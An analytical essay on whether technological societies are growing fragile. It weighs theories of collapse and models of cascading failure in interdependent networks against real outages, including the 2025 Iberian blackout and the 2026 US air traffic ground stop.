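A technological society becomes fragile only if its people cannot go back to something simpler. He observes that farmers discard old equipment and that techniques disappear when older workers leave. Software has the same problem even though it never wears out. An old program may run only on a new computer that imitates the original machine, which nobody can easily build because its production line was scrapped long ago.

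Failures must also be rare enough that the first one comes only after society has built systems too complex to maintain or replace. In software, for example, a serious security flaw sometimes survives for years through many versions of a program, and by the time someone finds it, the last version without it may be obsolete. Manheim suggests that a society could similarly be four or five steps past the last safe point, too far to retreat in time.

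He concludes from this that a firm that invests moderately in safety prevents most small failures, but also loses the warnings they would have given and keeps building. The argument is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone could read frequent failures as a sign of fragility and rare ones as a sign that fragility is building up unseen.

Lastly, failures must spread between systems or happen together. Otherwise society could use its working systems to mend the broken one. Manheim argues that efficiency makes joint failure more likely, because firms seeking the cheapest supplier end up with the same one. In one study he cites of consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, 12% to 13% of the firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers one step further back. Competing products can also share a flaw. The Spectre security vulnerabilities, for example,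 affected every processor that used a particular method of running predicted instructions early to save time.

His best-known example is Xirallic, a pigment that gives metallic car paint its glitter. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) reported that only one factory in the world made it, at Onahama in Japan. Carmakers had tried to reduce supply-chain risks, but after the March 2011 earthquake they found that their various paint suppliers all bought from this factory. Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors and Ford all used the pigment, and carmakers restricted orders for some colours.

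According to SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011), the earthquake did some damage to the plant, but it stayed closed mainly because it had lost its electricity and other utilities and was close to the damaged Fukushima nuclear power station. Manheim blames the tsunami for the shutdown, but SCI's account illustrates dependence slightly better.

It is still a poor illustration of collapse. The plant resumed production on 8 May, about eight weeks after the earthquake. Tierney, in *Production restored at Japan paint pigment plant*, reported that the plant's owner, Merck, would open a second production site in Germany before the end of the year. Sheffi and Lynn, whose *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* (2014) is Manheim's source for the case, say it hardly qualifies as a systemic disruption, since it only kept some customers from getting a car in a certain shimmering shade. The episode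 shows that a whole industry can overlook a shared dependency, and that a firm may add spare capacity once a failure has exposed the problem. Manheim gives no example of a single factory behind something people cannot live without, such as a chemical for treating water, which would be more worrying.

### Accidents that are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to fail. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. It applies to tightly coupled systems with interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand.

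When a system's parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, small failures that would be harmless individually can combine into what Perrow called a system accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may still be very rare.

Safety devices can make a system more fragile, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

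Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's case against piling on backups but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that this conclusion follows only if engineers have no remedy other than backups, which are among the least effective. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit how the sectors interact and keep aircraft far enough apart that someone can correct a mistake before it matters.

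This seems to me the most damaging objection to Perrow, because it uses his own diagnosis to find a cure.

A rival school of researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that good organisation can make complex, tightly coupled systems safe. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the habits this school recommends, such as learning from near misses and giving authority to the people closest to a problem. Dulac and colleagues reply that the systems it studied were safe largely because they were loosely coupled.

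Tightly coupled designs, however, often do more and do it more efficiently, as Dulac and colleagues acknowledge. Wide gaps between aircraft, for example, mean fewer landings per hour. Perrow's accidents may be avoidable in principle and still happen because nobody wants to give up that efficiency. But these accidents happen inside a single reactor or chemical plant, so using them to explain social collapse would require showing that whole economies are coupled as tightly.

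### The rising cost of complexity

Joseph Tainter reached a similar conclusion by studying ancient states. In his theory, societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, soldiers, laws and public works. They tend to choose the best solutions first, so later additions cost more and achieve less. A kingdom's first canal might water good land beside the river, while its tenth has to cut through rock to reach poor soil. Workers must dredge both every year. Eventually, upkeep consumes the reserves that the kingdom would need in a crisis.

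*Fragility in human progress* (2025), an opinion article, summarises Tainter's account of Rome. Roads, aqueducts and a sprawling bureaucracy took substantial resources to maintain, and as the returns on them diminished, the empire became more vulnerable to invasion and corruption. Decentralising the government might have helped, but it was politically and culturally unacceptable.

Tainter argues that societies become fragile by spending too much on solving problems, while Manheim blames too little spending on resilience. In both accounts societies end up without spare capacity, but the two lead to quite different advice. An official who had read only Tainter might cut an expensive emergency reserve because it seemed like one more layer of complexity.

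The main difficulty for Tainter's theory is that returns diminish only while methods stay the same. A new source of energy or a better technique can raise them again. For example, high-yield crops, fertiliser and machinery greatly increased harvests during the 20th century. Anyone who predicts a modern collapse from diminishing returns has to explain why such inventions will stop or come too late.

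Declining returns on complexity do not force a society to stay complex. In Tainter's own example, the Byzantine Empire cut its government and recovered. But a state can dismiss officials more safely than it can give up fertiliser, so a society whose food supply depends on its technology may not be able to simplify in the same way.

### Fewer small shocks and larger big ones

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) divides risk into four elements. A hazard is an event or process that could do harm, and a system's vulnerability determines how large the resulting catastrophe is. Amplification makes the catastrophe larger than the direct damage. For instance, one container ship, the *Ever Given*, cost billions of dollars in lost trade when it blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change, as when people lose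 a simpler technology and discover only after a disaster that they needed it.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think three trends are making the world more vulnerable. Countries are more connected. The number of air passengers, for example, rose from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. Diversity is falling, and food production increasingly relies on a few staple grains and a few large companies. People also depend more and more on technology that no individual fully understands. Like Manheim, they attribute this partly to incentives that favour efficiency over resilience.

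They concede that connection also protects people, because a region with a bad harvest can buy food from elsewhere. They borrow a comparison to 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

The paper is a conceptual framework and does not estimate how likely such a fall is. It cites Manheim on the loss of simpler alternatives, so its agreement with him on that point is not independent support.

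Recorded deaths from floods, storms and droughts have fallen a great deal over the past century, although the world's population has roughly quadrupled. This looks like strong evidence against the fragile world hypothesis, and the ladders help in judging it. Richer societies paid for the weather forecasts, sturdier buildings, medicine and food relief that helped reduce deaths. The decline rules out any claim that technology makes people more vulnerable to every kind of shock. It also shows that societies spend some of their new wealth on protection, contrary to the bleakest reading of Manheim's assumptions.

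But the record covers shocks that left most of the world able to help. Suppose that technology reduced deaths from ordinary disasters from 100,000 to 20,000 a year, but also created a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that a collapse would kill 4 billion people. The new risk would kill an average of 400,000 people a year, five times as many as the technology saved. Yet a century of records would have a 99% chance of showing only the improvement. The records would look the same if the risk did not exist, so they cannot be used to determine whether it does.

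Manheim himself raises a more direct challenge, computer networks. They contain vast numbers of parts that fail frequently, yet they are not fragile, because engineers designed them to store data in several places and keep working when hardware fails.

He replies that engineers plan for the faults they expect and then trim the backups to the minimum that meets their target, so there may be nothing to stop an unexpected fault. In an ecosystem, he says, several different species can often do the same job, whereas an engineer's backup is usually a near-identical copy that may have the same weakness as the original.

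That is a fair warning about the limits of planned resilience, but the example still weakens the case for calling the outcome "inevitable". Engineers made these networks larger, more efficient and more robust at the same time. Anyone defending the hypothesis must explain why others could not do the same for power, food and transport. The public-good argument is the best candidate, since a network's operator gains directly from keeping it running, whereas nobody owns the connections between a country's grid, farms and banks.

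### What would refute the hypothesis

A long period without a collapse would not refute Manheim's hypothesis, because he allows for rare failures. Perrow's theory has the same weakness. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that the absence of normal accidents in the past does not rule out a future one.

Trends in resilience would be more informative. Researchers could compare similar shocks over several decades and record how many people lost a service, how far the failure spread and how long the repair took. They could also check whether operators had kept simpler methods that worked at full scale when tested. Manheim's assumption about efficiency and resilience would be false if all of these improved in every critical system as technology advanced, for unexpected faults as well as familiar ones. Improvement in only some systems would not disprove it, because he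 needs just one critical system to keep getting more fragile.

Even then, a defender could say the trend might reverse in another century. No finite set of observations can refute a claim about what happens if development continues "indefinitely". The claim that fragility is growing now is testable, but Manheim supports it with examples and economic reasoning rather than measurements of this kind.

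EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes a weaker version, in which collapse is a major concern but not inevitable. The example of computer networks doesn't refute this version, because in this version societies may choose to build resilient systems. It is less striking than the original because collapse is no longer certain, and anyone who wants to act on it needs an estimate of how likely collapse is.

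## How failures spread between connected systems

In Manheim's account, fragility leads to collapse only if failures spread between systems or hit several systems at once. Electricity and communications are the obvious test case for spread because each depends on the other.

Physicists and engineers have both modelled how a failure might pass back and forth between two connected systems. The physicists found that connecting the systems makes a sudden, total failure much more likely, but the engineers found that it usually makes the power grid safer.

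### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents the physicists' model. A network is a set of nodes joined by links. In a power grid, the nodes might be power stations and the links power lines, while in a communication network the nodes are computers. A node's degree is the number of links it has inside its own network. The simplest version uses random networks, where chance alone decides which nodes are linked and the average degree is k.

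Each node in network A is paired with one node in network B, and each depends on the other. For example, a power station supplies electricity to a computer, and the computer controls the station, so if either fails, the other fails too. The pairing is also random.

To keep working, a node must have a working partner and belong to the main cluster of its own network, the one very large group of nodes that can all reach one another along the links. Physicists call this cluster the giant component. A power station that loses its route to the cluster counts as failed, even if it is undamaged.

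The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A, along with their partners in B.
2. Find the main cluster that remains in A. Switch off every node outside it, and switch off the partners of those nodes in B.
3. Do the same in B. Its links run between different pairs of nodes, so the losses in A have cut off some B nodes that nothing had harmed until then. Switch these off, with their partners in A.
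4. Go back to A and repeat until a round causes no new failures.

The paper's equations let us follow a case round by round. Suppose k is 4 and the initial damage removes 40% of the nodes, leaving 60%. The first round in A cuts the working share to 53%. In a single network, the losses would stop there. In the pair, the next three rounds cut the share to 43%, 39% and 36%. The losses then slow to two percentage points or less per round, which might lead an observer to think the worst was over, before they speed up again. By about the fifteenth round, nothing works.

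*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of this research, suggests that a small repair effort during the slow stretch might stop the cascade, because so little is failing in each round. The rounds would have to last long enough for someone to act, and the model does not specify their length in real time.

### Why the pair breaks suddenly

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial removal, and P the share that still work when the cascade has ended. For one large random network,

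P = p × (1 − e^(−kP)).

A node works if it survived the removal, which has probability p, and if at least one of its neighbours belongs to the working cluster. The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of them does. For a pair of networks with the same average degree, the solution that Buldyrev and colleagues derive amounts to

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))².

The bracket now counts twice because a node needs a working neighbour in both networks.

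The square makes the break sudden. Suppose k = 4 again, 61% of the nodes survive the initial damage, and the working cluster has shrunk to 1% of all nodes. In a single network, a node has about a 4% chance of having a neighbour in that cluster. After allowing for the damage, that would support a cluster of about 2.4%, so the cluster can sustain itself and even grow. In a pair, a node needs such a neighbour in both networks, and the chance of that is 4% of 4%, or 0.16%, which is too low to sustain the cluster. A single network can therefore shrink gradually towards nothing, whereas a pair has to keep a large working cluster or fail completely.

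*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review, compares a single random network with a pair of random networks that depend on each other. If each node has k links on average, the single network breaks up when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure falls below 1/k. For the pair, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With k = 4, the single network lasts until 75% of its nodes have been removed, but the pair lasts only until about 39% have. Just before the pair breaks up, 1.2564/k of its nodes, or about 31%, still work. Removing slightly more leaves almost none working.

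Extra links can make up for the coupling. If k rises from 4 to 8, the pair survives the loss of about 69% of its nodes, almost as large a share as the single network can lose when k is 4.

These thresholds are exact only for infinitely large networks. Buldyrev and colleagues also simulated damage just past the threshold in pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each. Some pairs fragmented completely, while others kept a working cluster. In a real network near its threshold, whether a failure was serious or total would depend on chance.

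### Why hubs stop helping

Unlike random networks, many real networks have a few hubs with very many links and many nodes with only one or two, an arrangement physicists call scale-free. A single network of this kind resists random damage very well, because a random failure will probably hit a minor node and spare the hubs that keep the network connected. Havlin and colleagues use this to explain why the internet copes so well with random failures.

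Hubs lose this advantage when two networks are coupled, and the networks whose nodes vary most in their number of links break first. Each hub depends on one randomly chosen node in the other network, which probably has few links and is easily cut off. When that node fails, the hub also fails, and all its links are lost.

Hubs also leave fewer links for other nodes. A network of 100 nodes with an average of four links each has 400 link ends. If ten hubs have 20 each, the other 90 nodes have about two each. A node with two links is easy to isolate, and in a pair of coupled networks its isolation also disables its partner in the other network.

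Designers could address both problems. Valdez and colleagues report studies in which the best-connected nodes no longer needed support from the other network, as if each had its own power supply. This made the pair of networks much more robust than giving the same independence to randomly chosen nodes.

In simulations that Havlin and colleagues describe, a pair of connected networks collapsed abruptly when 80% of nodes depended on a partner, but gradually when only 10% did. An emergency generator at a telephone exchange removes one such dependency, so the simulations give some theoretical support for this ordinary precaution.

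Geography complicates that advice, because the number of backup generators a country needs depends on where its systems draw their support from. The simplest version of the model cannot show this. Valdez and colleagues report that when researchers placed the nodes on a square grid, like towns on a map, and let a node depend on a partner at any distance, even slight dependence produced an abrupt collapse. When partners had to be close together, the decline was gradual. With partners at intermediate distances, damage in one place, such as from a flood or a bomb, could spread until it destroyed both networks if it was large enough to begin with.

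### A grid that someone is controlling

Engineers object that power grids do not fail the way the physicists assume. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) point out that when a power line fails, its electricity shifts at once to other routes. This may overload a line hundreds of miles away while leaving adjacent lines unharmed.

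They based their simulations on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, an average of about 2.4 links per node (k). Taken literally, the physicists' formula implies that two random networks with so few links could not work together even undamaged, because the threshold, 2.4554/k, would be above 100%. Real grids are not random networks, but this result shows that the formula is far from describing any particular country.

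Korkali and colleagues first modelled the grid without a communication network, comparing a simulation of shifting power flows with a simple one in which failures spread from neighbour to neighbour like a disease. The grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow simulation, so making a model more physically realistic does not necessarily lower the estimated risk.

They then added a communication network, linked to anything from none to all of the grid's nodes. After each minute of simulated time, a control centre collected readings from every node it could reach. It worked out the smallest cuts in generation and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, and sent out the orders. Korkali and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in what happens when something breaks:

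- **Ideal:** communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working when the power fails.
- **Non-ideal:** a communication node may fail when its area loses power. If half the local customers are cut off, for example, it has a 50% chance of failing.
- **Vulnerable:** the same, but a failed communication node also shuts down the generation and demand at its partner in the grid.

In each trial, 5% of the nodes failed at random at the start. The ideal and non-ideal grids became steadily more robust as more of their nodes were linked to the communication network. The vulnerable grid became steadily less robust, as did the physicists' model when Korkali and colleagues ran it on the Polish network.

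In the non-ideal version, failures can pass between the networks in both directions. A blackout disables some communication nodes, so the control centre can no longer stop overloads near them. Even so, the grid did better with communications than without them, because the control centre usually halted the cascade before losing many nodes. The physicists' model leaves out this benefit and includes only the harm that a second network can do.

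However, Korkali and colleagues assumed that their control centre's readings and calculations were always right. They mention that cyberattacks can reach more equipment in an automated grid, but they did not simulate one. They also calculated power flows with a standard simplification that holds the voltage at its normal level everywhere. Their result is good evidence that communications can stop a cascade of overloaded lines, but weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

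### What happens when the controller fails

Valdez and colleagues explain that both results can hold, depending on whether a power node stops when its control node fails. If the node keeps running, a communication network can only help. If it stops, every communication failure becomes a power failure, so more coupling means more risk, as the physicists found.

Buldyrev and Havlin helped write that review, which makes its concession about their own model more persuasive. They and their co-authors say the model cannot be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, which the 2010 paper mentioned "as an illustration only". They think such models show what kinds of behaviour are possible but do not predict how a particular system will behave.

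When a substation's control computer crashes, the effect on the power supply depends on the substation's design. In one design, the switches stay as they were and electricity keeps flowing, although the control room can no longer see or adjust it. In another, the substation disconnects itself whenever it loses contact, so a computer fault can black out a town. Both designs are equally automated on a normal day, so counting how many systems use automation is little help in assessing this step of the scenario. An inspector would learn more by unplugging the controller and seeing what the equipment does.

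A grid that keeps running without its controllers is safe only while conditions stay roughly the same. When demand rises in the evening, somebody has to adjust it. Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable version of their model as unrealistic because industry standards aim to stop power and communication failures from causing each other. But those standards describe what engineers intend, and Valdez and colleagues note that control system failures often played a crucial role in real catastrophic blackouts.

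### Islanding

The physicists' model also treats every node outside the main cluster as failed. In a real grid, a part that separates from the rest can keep working if it has its own power stations. Engineers use this to contain failures by splitting a grid into independent parts, a practice called islanding.

Suppose the north of a country generates 14 gigawatts and uses 10, while the south generates 6 and also uses 10. The north sends its spare 4 gigawatts south. A cascade starts in the south and threatens all 20 gigawatts of demand. If automatic switches cut the lines between the two, the north has to reduce its generation by 4 gigawatts, but nobody there loses power. The south must disconnect customers using 4 gigawatts within seconds, or it will go dark. Even if the south goes dark, the country loses only half its supply.

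Splitting the grid therefore keeps an island powered only if the island can balance its own supply and demand and control its voltage. A badly chosen split could leave a city in an island with no power stations.

In one version of the two-network model, separate clusters keep working if they are above a minimum size. Valdez and colleagues report that when even small clusters could survive, the sudden collapse tended to become a gradual decline. The sudden drop from 31% to nothing therefore depends partly on the assumption that separate clusters cannot survive.

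### Italy, 2003

Havlin and colleagues present the blackout that spread across Italy on 28 September 2003 as the real-world case of the two-network cascade. They attribute it to the coupling between the power grid and the communication network. In their maps of the country, one power station fails and four computer servers lose electricity. Three more servers are then cut off from the main communication cluster. The power stations that depend on these servers shut down, others lose their connection to the grid, and eventually more than half the system fails.

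The maps show a run of the model, not a record of what happened that night. The run used the real locations of Italian power stations and servers, with each server assigned to the nearest station. The rule that a power station shuts down when its server fails is one of the model's assumptions, so the maps cannot be evidence that Italian power stations did this.

The blackout began on the lines that carried electricity from Switzerland into Italy. Overloads on such lines can spread through a grid even when no communication network has failed.

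Valdez and colleagues make the more modest claim that the failing grid disrupted communications and transport, and that these disruptions made the grid fail faster. This is plausible, since operators who lose contact with a substation cannot adjust it. But on this account, the loss of communications only helped speed up the blackout and did not carry it from station to station. Deciding between the two accounts would require a log of when each server and power station stopped.

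### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation, a trade website, reports that 25,638 megawatts of demand were lost in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the blackout was the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind.

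It was unusual because the voltage rose too high. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment. Too much reactive power in one place pushes the voltage up. Lightly loaded power lines produce it, while generators, customers' equipment and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power flows across the grid went through two periods of oscillation. Operators calmed them by sending less power to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. These measures also raised the voltage, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* explains, but it was still within its permitted range.

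The final collapse took less than half a minute. The last of the times below is from Power Magazine, and the others are from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A generator's transformer disconnects, and 355 megawatts of generation are lost in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts are lost in Badajoz |
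| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts are lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each loss helped cause the next. When the voltage passed a set level, protective equipment disconnected a generator to prevent damage. The generator then stopped absorbing reactive power, and the load fell on the lines that had carried its output. Both effects raised the voltage further, which caused more generators to disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off.

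Engineers had designed the grid's automatic defence for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall. The system responds by shedding load, or disconnecting some customers to restore the balance. This happened in both countries, but ENTSO-E says that load shedding could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it removed more of what was holding the voltage down.

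The official scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, which was too long for the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to the part of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, and the grid had collapsed before 30 seconds had passed.

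The panel found that several factors combined to cause the blackout, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) counts at least 15. Spain let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required and were not penalised. Many generators had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

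The blackout also started an argument about renewable energy. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is a fair account of the technology, since the panel says the solutions are already technically feasible, but the rules under which renewable plants ran contributed to the failure.

Automatic equipment disconnected the generators quickly, but the shunt reactors, which could have lowered the voltage, had to be switched on manually. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had no time to connect the rest. EPRI, an electricity research institute, also notes that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such devices. More automatic switching of this kind would probably have made the cascade less likely.

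Neither group of models describes what happened. The failure spread inside one grid, and ENTSO-E's briefing does not list a communications breakdown among the causes. In the physicists' model, a node fails because it has lost its connection to the others. The Spanish generators were still connected when they failed, and the dangerous voltage reached them through that connection. Korkali and colleagues hold the voltage constant, so this type of cascade cannot occur in their simulations. Their simulated control centre also acts once a minute, while this grid went from its first major loss to complete separation in 27 seconds.

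The lines to France disconnected automatically, and this islanding protected the rest of Europe, which was almost unaffected apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of south-west France. By then, Spain and Portugal were losing generators too quickly to keep their grids running on their own.

Operators also used islands to bring the power back. They carried out black starts at some power stations and built a small working grid around each. Some of the first attempts failed. By 15:30 Spain had eight such islands, according to Power Peak Digest, and operators could begin joining them to the European grid. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that it took until 22:00 to restore power to almost half of the area. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator,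 reports that it was meeting 99.95% of demand by 07:00.

This outage fell short of a collapse, but at least seven people died, according to Heise online, three of them from carbon monoxide produced by emergency generators. The operators had help from the neighbouring French grid, which was still working. That help would not be available in a worldwide breakdown.

The dependence of power and communications on each other may matter more during the repair than during the cascade. Once the grid was down, crews had to coordinate the restart over telecommunications that were short of electricity. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, called the recovery "quite rapid" but wanted more black-start tests and a guarantee that telecommunications would last at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.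 A 24-hour reserve would have outlasted this blackout by some hours, but in a three-day restart the batteries would run out while crews still needed them.

Nobody can say with much confidence how long a harder restart would take. In October 2026, Spain's competition regulator criticised Red Eléctrica for poor coordination after the blackout and asked it to take more control of the power stations that restore supply. The regulator also warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

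## Breakdowns that people cause

Many breakdowns begin unintentionally, with people doing ordinary work, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal did. Others begin with sabotage or war. The human trigger can be very small, as a recent failure in the United States shows.

### A router in Arkansas

On Friday 13 November 2026, a technician was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a long programme to replace copper wire with optical fibre. The router was for a network that carries radar and radio signals to US air traffic controllers. The contractor L3Harris owns and runs the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

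At about 3:30 pm Eastern Time, the network began to receive roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This made the FAA's ageing equipment unstable, according to Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*, which summarises the agency's first account. The trouble spread to 17 of the 22 en route centres, where controllers direct aircraft at high altitude. Their radar and radio signals became intermittent, and MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that this sometimes affected backup lines as well as primary ones.

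The FAA responded with a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. International Business Times UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* reports that the stop began at about 3:54 pm and ended at 8:15 pm. It therefore lasted about four hours and twenty minutes, and the "nearly five hours" in many reports fits only if counted from the first instability.

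About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and the controllers' workload fell with each landing because almost no aircraft were taking off. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

The grounded flights were largely the result of a fallback that worked. Most passengers can wait a day for a flight, but a city can't go nearly that long without water, so few of the services in the collapse scenario could protect themselves by pausing.

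The 18,000 flights often cited in news reports about the event were those cancelled, not all those disrupted, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* specifies that the cancellations took place over three days. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations on 13 November alone and cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The same Straits Times article's figure of 1.5 million disrupted passengers is less reliable. It matches the data firm Cirium's estimate of how many people had planned to fly from US airports after 4 pm that Friday, whether or not their flights left.

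The cancellations outlasted the stop because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Of 827 diverted flights, 670 had returned to the airports they came from. By 15 November, cancellations had passed the 16,900 from Southwest Airlines' 2022 systems failure, the most US flight cancellations caused by any technology failure in 35 years, according to figures from the travel app Flighty in The Straits Times' *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage*.

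### Who or what caused the flood

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December. The technician had first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. When he returned on 13 November, the main fibre line had a fault he did not know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network.

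L3Harris had published a different explanation the day before. The company blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent conversion of one circuit from copper to fibre, and said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. The FAA had not independently confirmed this explanation when KSL, a Utah broadcaster, carried the story.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a third version on 2 December, telling senators that the router was sound but that L3Harris had placed and configured it so that messages circulated in a loop. Juniper Networks, the router's maker, had already claimed that the device worked as the installer had configured it, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

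L3Harris, Duffy and Juniper all had an interest in where the blame fell. Duffy was also asking Congress for an extra $50 billion to modernise the system. He and Bedford did accept some blame, Duffy for poor oversight of the contractor and Bedford for the whole event.

The explanations may all be partly right. A faulty fibre line could have made the new router repeat its messages, and an older type of router might then have handled the repetition badly. Engineers could test this by connecting the same two types in a laboratory, first over a sound line and then over a faulty one. If the flood of messages appeared both times, the line fault would not have been necessary to cause it.

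Investigators may take a while to settle the matter. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Duffy asked his department's inspector general on 2 December to examine L3Harris and the FAA's supervision of it. Duffy complained that the company had not handed over its network logs. L3Harris replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since 14 November.

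None of the explanations accounts for how one radio site could disturb most of the country's airspace. Asked why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had thought of El Dorado as a remote location with little or no effect on national traffic, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Despite its remote location, the site was closely connected to the rest of the network.

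Unlike a failed node in the physicists' model of coupled networks, which harms the others by dropping out, the El Dorado router did harm by staying connected and sending too much traffic. Disconnecting it fixed the problem. An engineer who had planned only for the loss of the site would have correctly concluded that the country could manage without it, but would have missed this kind of failure.

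Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out at the hearing that 68 earlier installations had gone without incident, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each installation had a 1-in-50 chance of bringing down the network, 68 in a row would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

There had been a warning in 2009, when a technician from Harris, a forerunner of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an outage that delayed 820 flights. The FAA introduced safeguards for network changes, but WSB Radio quotes Bedford as saying, "I don't think those have been effective". According to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), the previous nationwide ground stop, in January 2023, began when contract workers deleted files by mistake.

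### Five outages in six days

The ground stop may have attracted more suspicion because other systems failed around the same time. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* lists these failures, including one at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The hotel company Marriott also had a major outage on 17 November.

| Date (2026) | Organisation | What failed | Cause given by the organisation |
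|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and related services | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under load |
| 13 November | FAA | Radar and radio links | A flood of data after a router installation |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Banking services | An internal software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Online services | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | Classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

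Microsoft's outage is the best documented. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to their mailboxes. The defect had no effect until three ordinary conditions coincided. Maintenance had taken some servers offline, an automatic system had moved traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service) onto the same gateways, and North American use reached its daily peak.

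The overload then spread, because when a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to the others. If ten servers are each running at 80% of capacity, for example, losing two pushes the other eight to 100%, and the next failure overloads all the rest. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Barriers between parts of the network should have contained the damage, but they failed because of a separate problem.

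A rule that keeps the service running when one server breaks therefore helped spread the failure when many broke. Repair was slow because each server that came back received a backlog of traffic and went down again. Engineers had to take servers out of service in groups, restart them, install a correction, restart them again and let traffic return gradually. The main disruption lasted almost 24 hours. Email waited in queues, and Microsoft found no permanent loss of business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

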